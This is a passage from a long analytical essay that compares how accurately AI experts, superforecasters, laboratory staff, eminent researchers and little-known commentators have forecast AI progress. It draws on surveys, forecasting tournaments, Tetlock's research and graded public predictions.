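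The crowd wasn't very accurate in either direction. About 70% of its forecasts beat a guess that spread the probability evenly over the possible range, but its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus (higher is better, and an even spread scores zero). When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far off, with more results falling below its 10th percentile than between its 10th percentile and its median. If its forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many results would have fallen between the 10th percentile and the median as below the 10th percentile.

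An earlier Metaculus series used a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, who averaged 1.77 on numerical questions and showed no bias. That is far better than the later tournament's 0.70, but it comes from only 11 questions, all different from the later ones, so it is weak evidence that the experts improved the forecasts.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run fears

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero. The experts' better forecasts on four AI questions are therefore little reason to prefer their estimate of extinction risk.

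More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome a 99% chance and the experts 91%, a difference too small to show that either group understood AI better.

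## Surveys of AI researchers and laboratory staff by career stage and employer

The organisers of the forecasting tournaments sorted people into specialists and generalists and recorded little else about their jobs. Several surveys of AI researchers record years of experience, citations or employer, so they can show whether junior and senior people, or professors and company staff, expect different things. They mostly can't yet show which group is right, because most of the answers are about dates that haven't arrived.

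### A mostly junior crowd forecasts 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland found respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own contacts (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Of the 421, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

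Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results a year later with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Respondents could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
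| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
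| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially compared with the forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2022. On all five benchmarks, they were far more accurate than assuming no change from the starting values. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained the result, close to the 80% expected under perfect calibration. However, fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

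The nearly perfect median for FrontierMath is partly luck. Midway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, and those made afterwards were about 10 points too high. The combined median was 40%. An OpenAI employee who knew about o3 in early December could have cut the typical error by 20 points without being a better forecaster.

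The organisers also told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The outdated starting value may explain some of the 20-point miss. Some respondents also expected companies to withhold high hacking scores.

The revenue question's starting value was also out of date, because it used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, the three companies' combined annualized revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents who explained their forecasts expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. Respondents were much less accurate about revenue than about benchmark scores.

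The score on another set of questions depends heavily on one grading decision. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. But in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected that the weapons question could not be settled, because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Leaving that question out improves the score to 0.14.

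### Whether experience helped

This survey can't show that junior people forecast AI better than senior people, because it had no senior comparison group. About 60 of the 421 people surveyed had more than five years' experience, but the organisers didn't ask who was a manager, and someone with eight years' experience may still train models every day, as Dara does in the imagined laboratory.

Binksmith and colleagues charted the forecasts by years of experience and planned to check whether AI experts had done better than others, but the published analysis has no scores comparing them. A comparison by experience is still possible. With about 60 experienced respondents and 245 less experienced ones, that comparison could reliably detect a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it would miss a small advantage for either group.

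Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 with those who expected this later. The first group had a mean score of −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second had +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is trivial (p = 0.39). The first group made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but these were no more accurate, so someone's date for human-level AI was a poor guide to how well they would predict the next twelve months.

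Ajeya Cotra, who is well known for her research on AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey, and the prominent forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. The results of two people picked out after the scoring can't show how famous participants did in general. AI Digest is running the survey again for 2026, and most of its questions presumably can't be scored until the year ends.

### Published researchers by seniority, citations and employer

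A much larger series of surveys includes enough established researchers to compare career stages. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 15% of those they contacted replied.

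The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the dates people gave. This is limited evidence of agreement, because these comparisons used only about 200 respondents, divided into four groups of 36 to 65. A difference between the newest and longest-serving quarters would have shown up reliably only if it was about half a standard deviation or more.

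Views on the dangers of AI differed little by seniority. The table shows how many people gave at least a 5% chance that such machines would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
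| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Researchers with long careers in one field were somewhat less worried, while highly cited researchers were about as worried as everyone else. Company staff and academics both gave human extinction a median probability of 5%.

The wording of a question affected forecasts much more than career stage or employer did. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents in how many years there would be a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, and the combined answer was 17 years. They asked the other half how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and those answers implied 34 years. When they asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2116 instead of 2047, although the two events are nearly the same. Researchers whose answers shift by decades with the phrasing can't have very firm opinions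 for seniority to influence.

Senior researchers were also less likely to reply. People with more than 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the average rate, and company staff were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If the senior researchers who didn't reply were mostly sceptics, or mostly believers, the survey would understate the difference between career stages.

### How the dated milestones have fared

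Respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, fine-tuning a language model or building a website that takes payments. They gave all but six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues haven't scored these predictions. Some will be hard to score because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so the absence of a laundry-folding robot doesn't prove that the predicted date was too early.

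One milestone was for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, without further human input. Respondents expected this about 20 years after a bestselling novel by AI, which puts it in 2043 at the earliest. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026. Whether the proof strictly counts depends on how much guidance Alpöge gave, but the researchers' date looks far too late either way.

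That miss doesn't show whether junior or senior researchers forecast better, because Grace and colleagues report only the combined forecast. Each respondent considered four of the 39 tasks, so there were about 250 estimates per task, and a comparison by seniority would again involve small groups.

When Grace and colleagues asked the same question about every task in 2022, the 50% date was 2060, only a year different from the 2016 survey. Over the next year, in which ChatGPT was released, the date moved 13 years earlier. If researchers had understood in 2022 where language models were heading, they would have learned less from ChatGPT's release. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the shift to earlier dates reflects learning or the field's old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

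Researchers may not know each other's opinions very well either. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who publish on language technology and asked them to guess how their peers would answer. The respondents greatly overestimated how many of their peers believed that larger models and more data could solve real-world problems. This is a reason for caution when a senior researcher explains what "the field" expects, because the most prominent opinions at a conference may not be the most common. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The respondents made up about 5% of the target population of 6,323, so they may not be typical.

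### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has asked a single panel new questions about once a month since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of participation and can win prizes for accuracy.

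The four expert groups gave very similar forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Experts and superforecasters also mostly agreed, but where they differed, experts usually expected more progress. The public expected less progress than experts did.

Murphy and colleagues report the computer scientists' forecasts together, so their results don't show whether professors and early-career researchers differ. The group includes 41 professors and only eight people described as highly cited doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Murphy and colleagues deliberately chose prominent people, so even the junior members are not typical early-career researchers. The median computer scientist on the panel has 7,100 citations.

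The industry group is the closest to practitioners, and its members made roughly the same forecasts as the professors and economists. They expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading laboratories, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. At first sight, technical staff seem more cautious than the people who run their companies.

But only 20 of the 76 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The industry group was also the hardest to recruit:

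| Group | People considered or invited | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These figures use the list on which each person was found. Several people had moved into industry, which is how the group grew to 76. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the people the institute set out to reach but only 8% of those who answered, so Murphy and colleagues gave each of them about twice the weight. This correction works if the staff who answered think like those who didn't, but not if the people with the most striking inside knowledge stayed away, perhaps because they weren't allowed to discuss it, like the forecaster who skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score.

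### Early results from the panel

A few of the panel's forecasts can already be checked. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. This happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, more than a year before the end of 2027. Some forecasts were low because respondents thought the prize itself had to be awarded by the given date. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so many respondents considered the 2027 date almost impossible.

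In their written explanations, people with high forecasts most often cited a remark by the head of Google DeepMind in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. People with low forecasts mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them underestimated AI despite being a mathematician, writing that current AI seemed unable to do this sort of creative work at all. Overall, experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar probabilities, so the results didn't favour any group.

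The experts were also too cautious about programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of only 15 problems, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question's rules still guarantee a result of at least 33%, so the 2026 forecast was too low.

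By spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters expected AI to matter more than they had nine months earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares their ratings of AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Experts moved from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. This fits the idea that the experts understood the technology sooner, but nobody can check which group was more accurate until 2040.

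The spring survey also contained a forecast that can be compared with a simple trend. Panellists predicted the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI could complete 80% of the time. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. If this length doubled every seven months, as METR found for tasks that AI completes half the time, it would reach

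$$1.5 \times 2^{8.4/7} \approx 3.4 \text{ hours}$$

by the end of December, 8.4 months later. The experts' forecast was no different from extending the trend. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

The groups disagreed about longer tasks. The same trend would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027. Superforecasters expected that in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. The experts followed the trend for eight months and then assumed that it would slow down sharply, while the superforecasters stayed closer to it. Superforecasters usually expect slower progress than experts, but here they expected faster progress. This question should resolve within a few years.

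Experts gave a median date of 2050 for the arrival of AGI, and superforecasters gave 2047, both assuming that it arrives this century. AGI was strictly defined as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost.

Some of the panel's questions ask about the panel itself. To score forecasts of a vague event, the institute asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents probably overlooked this wording and gave the probability of each scenario instead. The two answers can differ widely. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely, and that everyone would recognise it if it happened, might expect nearly all panellists to choose "rapid". The institute corrected the wording of its report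 but maintained that its main findings held.

The institute planned from the start to measure each group's accuracy as questions resolved. Its reports on the late-2025 and spring 2026 surveys compare what the groups expect, not how accurate they have been. Because the same people answer month after month, the panel could eventually show whether industry staff forecast better than professors. It would be even more useful if the institute also recorded which respondents manage people and which train models.

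### Who chooses to work at a laboratory

In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups, polled in August, largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. The forecast can't be checked until 2030 unless AI makes such a discovery sooner.

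Inside knowledge could explain the gap, since staff see models before the public does. But people who expect fast progress also have more reason to join a laboratory, and those who join despite expecting AI to stall may soon leave. Employees also gain financially if their company's technology succeeds, which could bias them toward optimism.

A short calculation shows how much selection alone could do. Suppose that 70% of qualified engineers expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, so the odds are 70 to 30. If those engineers are $k$ times as likely as the others to join a laboratory, the odds among its staff are

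$$\frac{70}{30} \times k.$$

A share of 91% means odds of 91 to 9, which requires a $k$ of about 4.3. A laboratory could therefore end up with 91% believers even if nobody learned anything after being hired. If engineers started out with the same opinions as the public, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely to join as nonbelievers, and selection alone would be a less plausible explanation. Nobody seems to have measured either number.

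When employees join a company because they already share a belief, their agreement is weaker evidence for it, since they didn't reach it independently of that selection. Selection can also occur in universities, where researchers who doubt that larger models will lead to human-level AI may be more likely to stay. Differences between company staff and academics may therefore partly reflect disagreements that existed before they took their jobs.

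Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought a lot about extinction from AI gave it a median chance of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. This difference is hard to interpret. Thinking about a subject presumably improves predictions, as they note about a related question, but people who are already concerned may also think about it more.

People who went into AI because they expected fast progress may be right, but they will look like excellent forecasters whenever progress is fast and would look foolish if it were slow. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who gave the earliest dates for human-level AI did no better at forecasting the next year's benchmarks, which is one reason not to credit such people with special skill.

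A laboratory could test how much its staff's forecasts reflect who it hires and how much they reflect what people learn there by asking recruits for forecasts on their first day and again a year later. Any optimism they brought with them would show up in the first forecasts, while the effect of unpublished results they saw on the job would show up only in the second. People who turned down an offer would make a good comparison group, because they were able enough to be hired but never worked there.

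## Public predictions by laboratory heads, eminent researchers and little-known staff

Surveys publish medians, so no respondent has to answer for a bad guess. Company heads and prize-winning researchers make predictions under their own names to large audiences, and so do a few people who are not yet well known. This section first describes a large study that recorded both fame and accuracy, though its participants were experts on politics, and then grades some of these predictions.

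### Fame among political experts

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same, and the expert gave each a probability. Published totals range from about 28,000 predictions to 82,000, apparently because some writers count each question once and others count all three probabilities.

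Participants typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience, according to *Expert Political judgment*, a later summary of the book. They forecast better than Berkeley undergraduates but barely better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, says that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time.

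In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made virtually no difference to accuracy. The best predictor was how people thought. Tetlock called experts who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them foxes. The foxes forecast better. LeCompte's review of the book reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their minds by only 19% of the amount that probability theory required, and foxes by 59%. Marquette Law School quotes a summary that says the more famous experts did worse. The summary also calls fame the only consistent predictor, which goes too far given the difference between foxes and hedgehogs.

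Experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). Both correlations are modest. If the traits follow a bell curve, the more prominent of two randomly chosen experts would be the less balanced thinker about 59% of the time. If balance were the only link between prominence and overconfidence, their correlation would be about 0.28 × 0.37 = 0.10, and the more prominent expert would be the more overconfident one only about 53% of the time. Other links may make the true figure higher.

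Tetlock thinks causes run in both directions. Confident experts are more quotable, and they may also seek more attention. He gives the example of a television producer choosing between a guest who predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects little to change. The guest predicting a coup makes better television, even though the other is more likely to be right.

The experts in Tetlock's study had little reason to try their hardest, because he had to promise them anonymity and the study had no public winners or losers, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). *Tackling Tetlock* objects that he deliberately chose difficult and controversial questions, which leaves out the many things experts know and agree on. That objection weakens the comparison between experts and guesswork more than the one between famous and obscure experts.

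Eminent AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton also became famous for their research, whereas a pundit can become famous by sounding sure on television. Among the economists in the key-pressing experiment, citations had no clear effect on accuracy after controlling for rank and field. Tetlock's result is therefore a better reason to distrust confident media commentators than to distrust prize-winners.

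### Did older scientists resist Darwin?

Eminence might also do harm by tying people to the ideas that made them famous. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this on British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among the large majority who accepted it by 1869, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so.

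Peter Messeri studied 96 North American earth scientists and found that older ones were quicker to accept that continents move, the reverse of Planck's pattern. Most geologists still considered the idea absurd in the early 1960s. Those in the study who had accepted it by 1963 had been in the profession 19 years longer, on average, than those who hadn't. Younger scientists caught up only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (2025) describes the evidence on Planck's principle as mixed and suggests that older scientists were freer to hold unorthodox views because their jobs were safer.

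Neither study measures eminence directly, since many old scientists are obscure. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) comes closer, with research showing that after a star scientist dies, outsiders contribute more to the star's field, and their contributions are disproportionately likely to be highly cited. A star's funding and influence may therefore keep other people's ideas out of a field even if the star is not a poor forecaster.

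These studies are only loosely related to forecasting, because accepting a theory isn't the same as predicting when something will happen. They also cover only theories that succeeded. The senior geologists who backed continental drift early look wise today, but nobody has counted the senior scientists who were equally quick to back ideas that failed.

### Ten predictions about AI

The first seven predictions in the table come from company heads and eminent researchers, and the last three from people who were much less well known when they wrote.

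| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be capable of "any work a man can do" | 1985 | Wrong, far too early |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" within five years | 2021 | Wrong, too early |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | "Autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 2020 | Wrong, at least five years too early |
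| Yann LeCun, 2022 | A model trained on text is "never going to learn" that an object on a table moves with it | None | Wrong within about a year, too cautious |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Wrong on most readings, too early |
| Eric Schmidt, 2025 | "World-class mathematicians" that are AI-based within a year | 2026 | Right, or a few months late |
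| OpenAI, October 2025 | An "automated AI research intern" by next September | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned" | 2026 | Right, but it happened sooner |
| Jack Gallagher, October 2024 | In a year "we mostly don't use Adam anymore" | October 2025 | Partly right |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | A 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | December 2025 | Did not happen |

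Simon and Hinton had both done technical work on AI, so their errors show that such work doesn't prevent large mistakes about dates. Simon had helped write one of the first AI programs in the 1950s, and Hinton's methods underlie the systems that read X-rays. Both men are like Chen, the famous researcher in the imagined laboratory who also trains models.

Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists, and allowed that software might take ten years instead of five to outperform them. The ten years ended in autumn 2026. Software can match specialists on some kinds of scan, so whether his technical claim was right depends partly on which scans one counts, but the advice was clearly bad. American hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists in 2025. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about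 the timing but not the direction. Hinton was an expert in image recognition but knew much less about the rest of a radiologist's job, which includes talking to other doctors, deciding which scan to order and taking responsibility for the result.

Musk's robotaxis did not arrive in 2020. Tesla opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to watch for trouble. Musk has shifted other dates too. He expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, and later predicted digital superintelligence for 2025 or, failing that, "next year for sure".

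LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the opposite error. He argued in a January 2022 interview that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" could not learn it from text. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Their training text mostly predated the interview, so they are unlikely to have learned the answer from his example. It is still unknown whether he is right that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence, but the failed example is some evidence against his reason for thinking so, that text leaves out too much about the physical world.

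### AI-written code and the research intern

Whether Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was right depends on what "90 percent of the code" means. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, grades public AI predictions every year and marked this one false. She argued that lines of code are a poor measure, because anyone can write a script that produces millions of them, and that AI probably wrote less than 90% of the code merged at large technology companies at the time. One reader thought Amodei had meant lines of code. Another cited an evaluation that claimed the figure was too high even for Anthropic.

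AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was right about the direction of change but wrong about the date by a year. An error of that size hardly matters to someone deciding whether to study programming, but it makes the forecast useless to a company planning next quarter's hiring.

OpenAI's goal had a firmer deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). The second half of the plan is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

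On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared that the company had met the first goal, a research intern. The company defined this as a system that can complete clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. But in the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the word "intern", since human interns need help too, but it is some way from working alone for days.

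Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal "according to its own metrics". The company set the target, controlled the budget for reaching it, defined success and measured the result. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, but he isn't an independent judge either. The prediction still counts as a success because the announcement gave a month, the company published evidence when that month came, and the system does much of what the announcement described.

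It also differs from a prediction about the outside world, because a company can make its own plan come true. A year beforehand, OpenAI's leaders knew which models were in training and how much computing power they could give the project. That would give them an advantage over outsiders even if their judgement were no better. Such an advantage does not guarantee accuracy, as Musk had a similar one at Tesla and still made wrong predictions.

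### Little-known people, right and wrong

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is the usual example of a little-known person's foreseeing what famous people missed. He published this year-by-year story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described chatbots in 2022 that were fun to talk to but erratic, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, and AI assistants in 2026.

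The essay often predicted developments later than they happened. Kokotajlo expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. AI assistants were in everyday use well before 2026, when he expected them to be. He expected censorship and propaganda to split the internet into rival territories by 2026, which hasn't happened in the form he described. Overall, his record is impressive, particularly because his predictions were so detailed.

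Kokotajlo's essay is poor evidence that practitioners forecast better, though. He had trained as a philosopher, and when he wrote it he worked for a research group concerned with long-term risks. He didn't join OpenAI until the following year.

The early arguments for scaling, the idea that larger models trained on more data would keep improving, are a better example of builders forecasting well. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a language model's error in predicting text falls as the model grows. With enough data and computing power, the error $L$ followed

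$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $N_c$ is a constant. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the error by $10^{-0.076}$, or 0.84, so it falls by 16%. OpenAI's GPT-3, which the company described four months later, stayed close to the expected trend over a further hundredfold increase in computing power. In the same month the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen began to argue that still larger models would keep gaining abilities, at a time when many researchers dismissed the approach as brute force.

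They were right about something important, and the builders had data to support it. But the formula predicts only a model's error on text, not when a model will pass an exam or fix a bug. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended putting too much of a computing budget into larger models and too little into more data. Researchers at DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with Chinchilla, the model that Steinhardt later used in his calculation about MMLU.

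Gallagher's prediction also needed technical knowledge, because few people outside the field would have known to ask whether researchers would replace Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's values during training. He expected them to replace it because several rivals looked promising. One rival, Muon, became popular, and developers used it to help train two leading Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. Gallagher judged the outcome more mixed than he had expected.

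McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. Less than eleven months after the deadline, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had considered such a result unlikely even by 2030. McLau was wrong about the year and the company, but someone who had planned around that forecast would have been better prepared than someone who relied on the panel.

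Most of the failed predictions by little-known people have no such redeeming feature. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could, and the company did not have one by then. Someone posting as @chatgpt21 expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by the end of that year, but the best score was 37.2%. Another anonymous account predicted that Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six months of improvement.

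Taylor herself made the opposite error and underestimated AI. In 2023 she set a puzzle that asked for a 20-word sequence with a particular pattern of repeated words, and predicted that in 2025 AI would still fail at a similar task that people find easy. She later judged her prediction wrong, and by January 2026 two models could solve the original puzzle on the first attempt.

Taylor's list contains eleven graded predictions about 2025. Only one was fully correct. It came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had helped to choose. Another was partly right. Of the nine that were false or mostly false, eight expected too much of AI. Among the three most famous people on the list, Musk, Amodei and Marcus, one was fully right, compared with none of the other eight forecasters. Even if fame made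 no difference, there would be a 3 in 11 chance that the one correct prediction came from one of those three. Taylor points out that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI.

### Staff who contradicted the chief executive

The best comparison would be between predictions that an employee and a chief executive made about the same thing at the same time, and Tesla provides something close. On an earnings call in January 2021, Musk said he was highly confident that the company's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a person that year. In March, Tesla staff spoke to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and the department's memo of the call became public in May.

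According to the memo, CJ Moore, the director of Autopilot software, said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". Tesla's cars were at Level 2, meaning the driver must supervise them at all times. The staff said that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement. They could not say whether the cars would reach Level 5 by the end of the year at that rate. A Level 5 car can drive anywhere without a person. The cars were still at Level 2 when the year ended.

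The staff were right to be doubtful, but Moore directed a department, so he was a manager as well as a technical expert. The case compares people near the work with the head of the company, so it can't be used to separate the effect of hands-on work from that of rank. The two sides also had different audiences. Musk was talking to investors, who like to hear about rapid progress, while his staff had a reason to describe the system modestly because they were talking to a regulator that requires permits and reports for testing more autonomous cars.

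At Meta, the chief executive and an eminent researcher disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", and was spending heavily to build it. LeCun, who still worked for him, had been saying publicly that language models were a dead end on the way to human-level AI. LeCun left at the end of the year to pursue a different approach, and it is too early to tell who was right.

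Public records probably understate how often these disagreements occur. An employee who shares the chief executive's optimism can say so to a journalist at a conference, as Brown did, but one who disagrees has good reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders may learn of the disagreement only if a regulator takes notes or a court demands the company's emails.

### What the statements are for

Leaders rarely make predictions only to inform people. Musk promised robotaxis at an event for investors in April 2019, and Tesla raised more than $2 billion the following month. A laboratory that announces a date for an automated researcher shows recruits that it is ambitious and suggests to rivals that it may be ahead. Amodei's remark about code came in a discussion of what AI would do to jobs, so he may have wanted to alert people as well as to forecast.

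A sensible warning can look like a bad forecast. Suppose each year of being unprepared does society four times as much harm as each year of preparing too early. The best date to prepare for is then the one by which the danger has a 20% chance of having arrived, because the expected harms of moving the date earlier or later balance there (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Someone who publicly named that date would be too early four times in five, even with perfectly calibrated beliefs. Judging such a person fairly requires probabilities, which Amodei's statement about code did not include.

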